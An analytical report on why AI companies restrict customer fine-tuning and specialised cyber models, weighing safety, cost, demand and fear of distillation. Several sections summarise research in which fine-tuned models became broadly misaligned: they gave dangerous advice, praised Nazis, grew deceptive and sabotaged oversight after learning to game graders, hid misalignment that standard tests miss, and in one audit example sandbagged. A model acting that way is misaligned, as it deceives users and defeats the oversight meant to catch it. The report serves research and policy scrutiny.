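In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification. It now also considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which applicants cannot easily judge in advance. OpenAI tells applicants that fail verification to review the requirements and follow the instructions in its notice. Google asks customers to contact their account team and promises to respond to partners that meet its criteria, but its program page does not list in detail what they must show.

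Anthropic is the most specific about how it vets applicants. It lists the documents it wants and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, also gave reasons for refusing an organization, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval.

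Some vagueness about who qualifies is defensible, since a complete checklist would show an impostor what to forge. But vagueness also makes unfair decisions hard to detect. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable a model is, not who gets access to it. Outsiders can compare a release decision with that framework, but they have no similar standard for judging why one security firm got access and another did not.

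### The US government's role

In June 2026, the US government began to influence these decisions directly. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of their launch to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners that the Trump administration had approved, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Ordinary customers could not use the model, even with its safeguards on.

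OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" and that it expected a wider release within weeks. By August it was running GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual filters and offering approved defenders a version without them. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again and restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations after the government agreed.

The government's influence seems to have continued after June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval, though the White House called participation voluntary. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, but Anthropic's rules support part of the account, since Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized access together with the US government. OpenAI's current rules mention only its own review.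 Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the US and abroad.

Monitoring adds to the concern, because a foreign bank that uses Mythos to search for flaws in its own systems would leave a record of them with an American company. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility". Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at the retained data, deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases and does not train models on it. Those promises would not by themselves stop a government from demanding the data.

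## Does customer fine-tuning damage safety behaviour enough to justify limits?

OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted security firms less cautious versions of their models, but they do not let those firms train the models themselves. One possible reason is that a customer's training could damage a model's safety behaviour without anyone noticing. The full argument has four steps:

1. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals and values, even when the customer means no harm.
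2. Providers cannot reliably detect the damage from the training data or by testing the tuned copy.
3. The harm that a damaged copy can do grows with the model's abilities.
4. Fewer people should therefore be able to fine-tune the most capable models.

Experiments give good support to the claim that fine-tuning weakens refusals. The claim about detection is only partly right, because ordinary tests find some kinds of damage and miss others. The evidence justifies testing every tuned copy and being stricter with the strongest models, but not closing fine-tuning of older and mid-range models, as OpenAI is doing.

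### Refusals weaken after harmless training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on public datasets of ordinary questions and answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's rules prohibited. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the share of responses that scored 5.

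| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of response to about 105 of the 330 instructions, up from about 18. Its refusals weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, so a test that covers only a few subjects could miss most of the damage.

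Qi and colleagues also tried mixing refusals of harmful requests into the Alpaca data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 such examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. The examples helped, but the rate stayed far above the original 5.5%, and adding more made little difference.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes several of researchers' explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Here are" usually goes on to help. If a customer trains the model on 1,000 helpful answers and no refusals, helpful openings become more likely for every request, including dangerous ones. Another explanation is that a model learns from far more text in its original training than in its safety training,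 so it easily returns to its earlier behaviour.

The choice of harmless examples also affects how much fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour, according to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). The average damage across public datasets is therefore a poor predictor of the damage from a particular customer's file. A hospital's discharge notes, for example, might do more damage than the public dataset Alpaca, or almost none.

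Fine-tuning seems to change how a model responds to harmful requests more than its ability to recognize them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that refusals weaken, but a simple calculation on the model's internal activity can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If this holds for large closed models, a provider could use the same calculation to block harmful requests that the fine-tuned model no longer refuses.

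GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are now old models, and safety training has changed since. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models that use all their weights for every token. That looks milder than the 2023 results, but the tests were different. Neither result predicts how much safety behaviour a model like GPT-6 Astra would lose, and outsiders cannot find out because OpenAI does not let customers fine-tune it.

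### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change much more than refusals. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in conversations unrelated to code, the tuned model praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated subjects emergent misalignment.

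The tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team picked because they had produced interesting behaviour. On a set of 48 questions, the rate was 6%. The 6% figure is the better guide to how often the problem occurs, because the team chose those questions before seeing the answers.

Betley's team also trained two control groups of models. One learned to write secure code for the same tasks. The other learned to write the same insecure code, but for users who requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Since the second group trained on identical answers, flawed code alone could not explain the effect. The team suspected that the original model had learned to act with the bad intentions of someone who secretly gives users insecure code.

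Dubiński and colleagues later found that the second control group was not entirely safe. When they worded the test questions like the classroom requests in the training data, GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate was 0.3% for GPT-4o and close to zero for GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code.

Data other than code can also trigger misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are also harder for providers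 to spot in a customer's file.

It is less clear that ordinary customers would cause this by accident. In these experiments, GPT-4o itself was instructed to write the wrong advice, and every answer in the file was wrong. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A file with a few honest mistakes is much safer than one that is wrong throughout.

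Restricting customers to reinforcement fine-tuning would not remove the risk. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. In a more realistic test, a model learned to earn high scores on real coding tasks without solving them properly. It became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, though it did not become broadly misaligned. A customer with a badly written grader could unknowingly cause the same kind of learning.

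### How common is it, and can training avoid it?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, with two runs for each. They compared the secure and insecure versions to separate emergent misalignment from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one.

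In their test, models had to finish sentences. One began with the narrator being betrayed by someone they had trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code had the narrator end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code had the narrator track the person down with a gun.

In most cases, the model learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still aligned after 8 of 40 training steps in both runs, and had by then learned at least 93% of the task. Across the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training at the last safe point kept 93% of the task performance on average.

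Customers fine-tuning a closed model can't easily stop training before misalignment appears. OpenAI saved copies only after each full pass through the data, and in these experiments misalignment appeared partway through the first pass. Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained GPT-4o with a much lower learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A provider could limit the learning rate for every customer without closing the service.

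The remedy works less well when the training content is itself about harm. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on their main test, and none could avoid this while keeping 90% of the task performance. This is partly a matter of definition, because a model that has learned to give reckless medical advice will do badly on questions about human safety. On a separate test of truthfulness, only 7 of the 12 got worse.

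*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is. Narrow training also produced misalignment in its experiments, but the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the data. This makes accidents harder to predict, because a customer might avoid the problem by luck and then trigger it with a slightly different version of the same file.

### Causes and repair

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns, called features. They compared the features before and after training on bad advice and found one they named the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's internal activity made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned copy made the copy behave better.

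These results suggest that the model already contains something like a villain, which bad training examples bring out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rates back close to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm.

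This account also explains why repair can look easy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, training a misaligned GPT-4o on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found that similarly quick repairs in its own experiments came largely from differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

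Dubiński and colleagues found that training meant to repair a misaligned model can also hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, when they asked it to format its answers as Python code. The repair had removed most of the misalignment, but standard tests would have missed what remained.

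### Can a provider find the damage?

Screening the data will not prevent most of these accidents. Alpaca is a set of ordinary questions and answers, and insecure code and bad car advice fall outside what a scan for harmful content like Microsoft's checks for. A stricter scan could check for errors and security flaws, but that would require judging whether a customer's answers are right in every field from law to car repair. It would still pass correct and harmless examples that happen to weaken refusals.

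Testing the tuned copy is a much better way to find out whether it has stopped refusing harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found the damage in GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 330 instructions and an automatic judge, and a provider can run the same kind of test on every copy. OpenAI does roughly this with its checks in thirteen categories of harmful output. Providers can detect this type of damage if the test covers enough subjects and the pass mark is strict.

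Emergent misalignment is harder to detect because it can depend on context. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the prompt asked for an answer in Python format, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

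A software company could overlook safety problems caused by its own fine-tuning. Suppose it trains a model on its old code, some of it insecure, together with several thousand polite customer-service conversations. The fine-tuned model behaves well in a general safety test, but the company uses it mainly for code, where problems are most likely to appear.

A test can also miss rare misbehaviour by chance. If a copy gives misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, a test of 100 answers will contain none about two times out of three (0.9959^100 ≈ 0.66). With 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing none falls to about 2%. A million requests of the same kind would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

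Providers could improve their tests by rewording the questions to match the customer's examples, since damage to safety behaviour tends to appear in contexts that resemble the training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes giving an AI agent the training file, the original model and the tuned copy. The agent reads the examples, questions both models and rates how risky the fine-tuning job is. Such an agent could also reword the test questions for each customer, which would be too expensive for staff to do by hand.

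A provider can also inspect its own model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned copies from aligned ones by how active the toxic persona feature was, sometimes before the copies gave any misaligned answers in tests. This helps only if the provider knows which features to watch, and Wang and colleagues found this one by studying copies they had deliberately made misaligned. Someone who sets out to remove a model's safeguards can do more damage than a careless customer and may also try to hide the damage from these checks.

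### Does the harm grow with the model's ability?

The expected harm from weaker refusals depends on how often people ask for dangerous help, how often the fine-tuned model gives it, and how much the answer helps them. Fine-tuning makes the model give such help more often, and the help is more useful when the model is more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost many of its refusals through fine-tuning in 2023, but it could have given a would-be attacker little that a search engine could not.

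OpenAI made a similar judgment about much more capable models. In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or computer security. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The day before, it had opened GPT-4.1 to fine-tuning. If OpenAI's assessment was right, even a copy of GPT-4.1 that had lost every refusal would have posed no severe risk in those areas.

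That no longer holds for the newest models. Claude Mythos can write working attacks on disclosed flaws, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completes nearly all the advanced security requests that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses. A customer who accidentally weakened Sol's refusals would probably not unlock all of the Cyber model's abilities, since OpenAI trained that model further in security skills, but even a partial loss of refusals could be serious.

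Larger models may also be easier to damage. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, across GPT-4o and the 12 open-weight models, size had a correlation of 0.67 with the severity of emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, and 0.90 after training on reckless medical advice. Among the open-weight models, consistent misalignment from insecure code appeared only in those with more than 200 billion parameters. This pattern comes mainly from a few very large models, and size is only a rough measure of ability, but it is a reason for more caution with the biggest models.

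Even with more capable models, however, not every accident is dangerous. If a hospital tunes a copy to draft discharge notes for its own doctors, weaker refusals matter little because the doctors are not asking for harmful material such as malware. The risk is greater if the public can talk to the copy. Qi and colleagues describe a school that trusts the original model's safety and ends up with a tutor that gives students harmful answers. Emergent misalignment matters most when a copy works as an agent, because it can then take harmful actions that nobody requested.

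### Fine-tuning in the companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic comes closest to stating the safety argument. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. The protections require tests showing that attackers are very unlikely to get such help consistently. Anthropic warns in a footnote to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that these tests may be difficult or impossible to pass "if unmoderated fine-tuning access is provided to untrusted users" or if a model's weights are released.

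The warning in the footnote concerns access that is both unmoderated and open to untrusted users. Anthropic could therefore offer moderated fine-tuning to the public, or less restricted fine-tuning to vetted customers, without contradicting it.

For models at the lower level, ASL-2, Anthropic said it would filter customers' fine-tuning data for harmful material and automatically test tuned models to make sure their safety features had not degraded. It allowed exceptions only for a few extremely low-risk uses involving company personnel. These rules also apply at ASL-3, which adds to ASL-2's protections. Anthropic's account of the new deployment measures for Opus 4 covers filters, monitoring, rewards for finding weaknesses and exemptions for vetted users, but includes no new measure for customer fine-tuning.

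Anthropic's record only partly fits the safety argument. Customers could fine-tune its weakest Claude 3 model, and no public service has offered fine-tuning of a model under ASL-3. But Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the danger threshold for ASL-2. Its rules would have allowed it to offer filtered and tested fine-tuning of that model, and it did not, so something other than this threshold must have kept 3.7 Sonnet closed.

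Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In the July 2026 version, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Its summary of those protections mentions filters, access controls and security, but not customer fine-tuning. For more dangerous models, it recommends that developers guard against unauthorized modification, including the use of stolen weights, but this does not cover approved training jobs that customers pay for.

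OpenAI ties safeguards to a model's abilities more generally. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

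Under this approach, customers could fine-tune weaker models freely, but stronger models would need more protection, because a refusal that a customer can train away is a poor safeguard at the High level. This would not explain why OpenAI is ending customer fine-tuning of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI says fell below that level.

### Could screening, testing and monitoring be enough?

The strongest objection to limiting access is that the provider controls every stage of a hosted fine-tuning job. It can screen the training data, set safe limits on training, test the tuned model and monitor its use, so one stage may catch a problem that another misses. If the provider finds a problem later, it can switch the tuned model off, which is impossible once someone has downloaded an open-weight model.

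Suppose that screening, testing and monitoring each miss 20% of dangerous copies. If the misses were independent, only 0.8% of dangerous copies would get past all three. In practice the misses are related, because some training files that pass screening have effects that appear only in unusual contexts, and copies trained on them can pass testing too. The share that gets past all three could therefore be much closer to 20% than to 0.8%.

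A big advantage of monitoring is that a customer's fine-tuning does not change it. Anthropic's ASL-3 filters are separate models, so they would remain in place if a fine-tuned copy lost its refusals. But at first they covered only biological weapons, and they were never designed to detect a copy that gives bad financial advice or writes insecure code without telling the user.

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, removing the filters made almost no difference, but Sol's own refusals were still intact, so the test does not show how well filters work alone. A more useful test for fine-tuning would leave the filters on and use a copy of Sol that has lost its refusals. If that copy still completed only a few percent of dangerous requests, there would be much less reason to keep customers from training the model.

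Google still lets its cloud customers fine-tune Gemini 3.8 Flash, which lends some support to this objection, since Google evidently considers the risk manageable for a recent mid-range model. So far it has not extended that judgment to Gemini 4. An absence of known disasters would also prove little, because a customer may never learn that its tuned copy has become less safe, and may not tell anyone if it finds out.

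Testing customers' tuned models would provide better evidence. A provider could let outside researchers compare a random sample of them with their base models, using both standard questions and questions worded like each customer's data. If nearly all the tuned models that had passed the provider's checks behaved as safely as their base models, closing access would be hard to defend on safety grounds. The sample would have to include tuned versions of the provider's strongest models, perhaps from a trial with vetted customers, since good results for a Flash model might not apply to them.

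Researchers would also need to submit training jobs known to be damaging or safe, then count how many damaging ones the provider catches and how many safe ones it stops by mistake. Suppose 1% of 100,000 jobs would produce a dangerous copy of the model, and the provider's checks catch 95% of those but also stop 2% of the safe jobs. The provider would catch 950 dangerous jobs, miss 50, and wrongly stop 1,980 safe ones. Missing 50 might be acceptable for a model like GPT-4.1, but missing even one could be unacceptable for a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon.

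## How far do cost, demand and fear of copying explain the limits?

OpenAI is closing fine-tuning of GPT-4.1, a model it judged unable to cause severe harm even without safeguards. Safety therefore cannot explain every limit. Other possible reasons are the cost of running tuned copies, weak demand for them, and fear that customers will use them to copy a company's best models.

Cost and demand explain well why old models were withdrawn. They explain less convincingly why new, cheap models are closed to tuning. Fear of copying may be part of the reason, but anyone with ordinary access to a model already has most of what they need to copy it.

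### Why tuned copies cost more to run

A graphics chip (GPU) running a language model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Providers spread this work by batching, or processing many customers' requests together. If 32 requests use the same model, the chip can fetch each weight once for all 32.

This saving disappears if each request needs a different full copy of the model. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the chip fetches 16.8 million numbers to serve 32 requests to one model, but 537 million if each request uses its own copy. With LoRA adapters of 131,072 numbers each, it fetches the shared table once and the 32 adapters, about 21 million numbers in all.

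*S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that works this way. It runs the base model's calculation for the whole batch, then adds each customer's adjustment separately. The adjustments take extra computation, but much less than the shared batch saves. Adapters also save storage, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains. If a base model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and each adapter takes up 1, then 1,000 full copies need a million gigabytes, while one base model with 1,000 adapters needs 2,000.

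Adapters still add some cost. In the systems that *InfiniLoRA* (2026) reviews, they share GPU memory with the base model and with the intermediate results stored for requests in progress, so a chip that holds more adapters has room for fewer requests.

A rarely used adapter doesn't have to stay in GPU memory. *LoRA Land* (2024) served 25 tuned copies of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to thousands of users from one GPU. The system loaded each adapter when a request arrived and could move idle ones to ordinary memory or disk.

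A rarely used base model is a bigger problem because it is far slower to load. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud serves many models on shared hardware. In an hour of its traffic, over 90% of the models got few requests. Alibaba cut the number of GPUs it needed from 1,192 to 213 by letting models share them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. The result covers hosted models in general, but it suggests that rarely used models waste a lot of hardware and that a provider can recover much of it.

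Adapters therefore save little money once most customers have stopped using the base model. The provider saves money by retiring the tuned copies along with it, but customers then have to pay for retraining and retesting.

OpenAI tells developers that they may sometimes be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity. This suggests that the main obstacle to keeping old models available is paying for the hardware, though OpenAI does not say whether the offer covers fine-tuned copies.

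### When does a tuned copy pay for itself?

As of late November 2026, Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base price for a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash running in a specific region, such as the US or the EU. On its global endpoint, which doesn't tie requests to a region, a tuned copy costs the same as the base model. Google made the global endpoint available for tuned Gemini 3 models on November 2.

In the US or EU, the untuned model costs $1.65 per million input tokens and $9.90 per million output tokens. The tuned model costs $2.475 and $14.85. Let P be the length of the original prompt, Q the length of the prompt after tuning, and R the length of the reply, all in tokens. The two options cost the same when:

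2.475Q + 14.85R = 1.65P + 9.90R

Q = ⅔P − 2R

With a 5,000-token prompt and a 300-token reply, tuning saves money only if it cuts the prompt to less than about 2,733 tokens, a reduction of more than 45%. If the model also writes 1,000 reasoning tokens, which Google bills as output, the prompt has to shrink by more than 85%. If the output is more than a third as long as the original prompt, tuning can't save money, because the premium on the output exceeds anything saved on the input.

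Caching makes tuning harder to justify. Google charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 tokens are instructions and examples that never change, and tuning makes them all unnecessary. The table shows the cost of a million requests with 300-token replies and no reasoning, assuming the cache works every time.

| Where the model runs | Untuned, no caching | Untuned, with caching | Tuned, 500-token prompt |
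|---|---|---|---|
| US or EU | $11,220 | $4,538 | $5,693 |
| Global endpoint | $10,200 | $4,125 | $3,450 |

A European hospital that must keep its data in the region would therefore pay more for the tuned copy than for the full prompt with caching. On the global endpoint, tuning saves $675 per million requests. Training on 1,000 examples of 800 tokens, with three passes, costs only $24. But if staff time to prepare and check the examples costs $10,000, the customer needs about 15 million requests to recover that.

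A newer untuned model can also cost less than a tuned older one. Google is selling Gemini 3.8 Flash at half price until the end of 2026. At that price, a million of the same requests to the untuned 3.8 Flash cost $1,838 on the global endpoint with the full prompt cached. When the discount ends, they will cost $3,675, slightly more than with the tuned 3.5 Flash.

Google's prices are only a rough guide to its serving costs. It charges no premium for tuned copies of Gemini 2.5, so the premium on tuned Gemini 3 models may partly reflect what customers are willing to pay. These models also use up a customer's reserved capacity faster than untuned ones, according to Google Cloud.

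### Have better models made tuning unnecessary?

OpenAI gave better models and cheaper prompting as its reasons for closing fine-tuning. The example supports the claim about price for customers who repeatedly send the same long instructions, but it provides no evidence about quality.

There is little public evidence on how much fine-tuning improves quality, and most of it concerns older or smaller models. *LoRA Land* found in 2024 that small tuned models could rival GPT-4. At the Swiss hospital that tuned Mixtral to write discharge notes, physicians rated the tuned model's notes only slightly higher than those produced with four sample notes in the prompt, but the tuned model's notes matched the hospital's usual wording much better. These results suggest that a few good examples can replace tuning for general quality, but not always for style.

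A better test would compare tuned and untuned copies of the same current model, with equal effort spent on prompting each. Outsiders can run this test on Gemini 3.8 Flash but not on GPT-6.

Like OpenAI, Google Cloud advises customers to start with prompting and to tune only if that isn't enough. It suggests having at least 100 examples. Yet Google kept adding tunable models in the autumn of 2026, so a company can recommend prompting first without closing its fine-tuning service.

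Longer prompts can replace tuning only up to a point. Gemini 4 accepts about a million tokens, so one prompt could hold all 1,000 examples from the training file, which total 800,000 tokens. But even at the cached price of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in the family, sending them a million times would cost $60,000. Sending only fifty of them that many times would cost $3,000. Prompting is the better choice when a few dozen examples are enough, but tuning makes more sense for a task with hundreds of odd cases.

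Usage figures don't show whether demand fell. The totals OpenAI gave in 2024 work out to dozens of tuned models or more per organization, but many of them were probably trials. Microsoft's 2026 customer count covers a different service. Neither company has published a series that shows a trend.

Some demand also moved elsewhere. 龙, in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, cites an August 2026 report by The Information that the legal AI company Harvey and the coding company Cursor had begun training their own models to depend less on OpenAI and Anthropic. Harvey had been a showcase customer for OpenAI's custom models in 2024. When such a customer leaves, the provider sees less demand for tuning even though the customer is training more.

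### Distillation and the fear of copying

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). For example, a company that wants a cheap legal assistant could collect a strong model's answers to 50,000 legal questions and train a smaller model to reproduce them. The student gains some of the teacher's ability for a fraction of what the teacher cost to develop.

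Developers object when competitors distil their models without permission. According to 龙, Anthropic warned in an August 2026 risk report that a distilled model could inherit dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The article lists distillation among the pressures on Anthropic and OpenAI to narrow access to their models. It also cites a former Anthropic researcher who thought preventing distillation completely was basically impossible.

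Google Cloud offers the same technique as a product. Its *Gemini Distillation Service*, which opened to approved customers in May 2026, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to train the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The customer supplies only prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes up to five answers to each, and the smaller model trains on those answers and on the raw reasoning behind them. Google itself then hosts the trained model.

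Under a much broader arrangement, Apple reportedly has full access to Gemini in its own data centers and may distill smaller models from it, including from its reasoning (The Decoder, *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*). Google therefore seems less concerned with distillation itself than with who does it, on what terms and where the resulting model runs.

Fine-tuning could help a customer copy a model without permission. The customer might train the model to expose its hidden reasoning, refuse less, or answer in the form most useful for training the imitation.

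But someone can copy a model without fine-tuning it, by training another model on its ordinary answers. The output tokens for 50,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each from Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $1,200 at list prices. The answers would leave out any hidden reasoning, but the copier wouldn't have to give the developer a training file that might reveal the plan. Anyone who wanted to copy OpenAI's abilities in late 2026 would also learn more from ordinary requests to GPT-6 than from a tuned version of an old model such as GPT-4.1. Fear of copying is therefore a plausible reason to keep new reasoning models closed to tuning, but not a plausible reason to withdraw old ones.

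### Which explanation fits which decision?

If cost and low demand explained the limits, companies would withdraw old and little-used models, even harmless ones. If safety were the reason, they would restrict their strongest models and leave weaker ones open. Fear of copying would also lead them to restrict their strongest models, especially those with hidden reasoning.

| Decision | Cost and low demand | Safety | Fear of copying |
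|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ends tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Good fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| OpenAI keeps the cheap GPT-6 Luna closed | Partial fit | Uncertain | Good fit |
| OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Astra closed | Partial fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Microsoft tunes GPT-5 by invitation only | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Google skips Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash but opens 3.8 | Good fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
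| Google has not opened Gemini 4 | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Anthropic opens only Claude 3 Haiku | Partial fit | Good fit | Good fit |

Google's Flash models are the clearest case of cost and demand explaining the limits. Google released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within about six weeks and allowed tuning only of the newest. Preparing a model for tuning takes engineering and testing, which makes little sense for a model that customers will soon leave. A company worried about danger or copying would be unlikely to withhold tuning from two models and then allow it for their successor.

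Cost and demand also best fit OpenAI's closure of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. However, OpenAI gave short notice for these models without explaining why, and its policy allows less than the usual six months when safety or compliance concerns require it. Such concerns could therefore be the reason for the short notice, though OpenAI has not said so.

The limit on fine-tuning GPT-6 Luna is harder to explain by cost. OpenAI recommends the model as the replacement for several older ones, so it probably has many users, and adapters save the most on a heavily used base model. OpenAI could also have charged more for tuned copies, as Google does in some regions. Cost would justify closing the service only if few customers would pay enough to cover the work, or if OpenAI had a better use for the same staff and chips. Both are plausible, but OpenAI has published nothing that would let outsiders check.

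For the strongest models, the explanations overlap too much to separate. If only a few invited customers can fine-tune GPT-5, misuse is limited, copying is easier to spot and less hardware is needed. Commercial rivalry with customers would lead to the same choice. 龙 reports that some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may reserve its best technology for its own applications, which increasingly compete with its customers' products.

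Google's next decisions on Gemini 4 may help explain the limits. If Google allows fine-tuning of Hydrogen, which is built for speed and low cost, but still doesn't allow it for the more powerful Carbon and Argon long after their release, that will strengthen the case that safety or fear of copying explains the limits, rather than delay or engineering effort. If it allows fine-tuning of Carbon or Argon on the same terms as Flash, safety and fear of copying will look less important, at least at Google.

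## What do the limits cost researchers and auditors, and do they move the risk elsewhere?

Researchers and auditors fine-tune models to find out what they can do and how easily their behaviour changes. Many have used the same commercial services as other customers, so they lose access when a company closes its service.

Researchers and auditors lose the most when they cannot fine-tune the newest closed models, because no open-weight model is as capable. The limits also protect the public most when they apply to these models, but only for a while. Anyone refused by a closed provider can train an open-weight model instead, and the best of those are roughly four to seven months behind. For older models such as GPT-4.1, the limits give almost no protection against misuse, because stronger open-weight models already exist.

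### What fine-tuning shows that prompting cannot

Suppose an auditor tests whether a model can translate a rare language, and the model gets 20% of the test sentences right. The model may lack the ability, have it but rarely use it, or be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The auditor can try better prompts, but failing to find one that works is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the auditor instead trains the model on 50 translated sentences and its score on new ones jumps to 70%, the model must already have had much of the ability, because 50 sentences are too few to teach it.

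Fine-tuning can also uncover dangerous knowledge. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that models learn undesirable abilities from internet text. Developers try to remove these abilities with further training, but fine-tuning on a few new examples can bring them back. An auditor who can only send prompts may therefore report that a model lacks an ability that is only hidden.

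Researchers can also use fine-tuning to test how robust a model's safety training is. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless data weakens its refusals, which they could not have learned from prompts alone.

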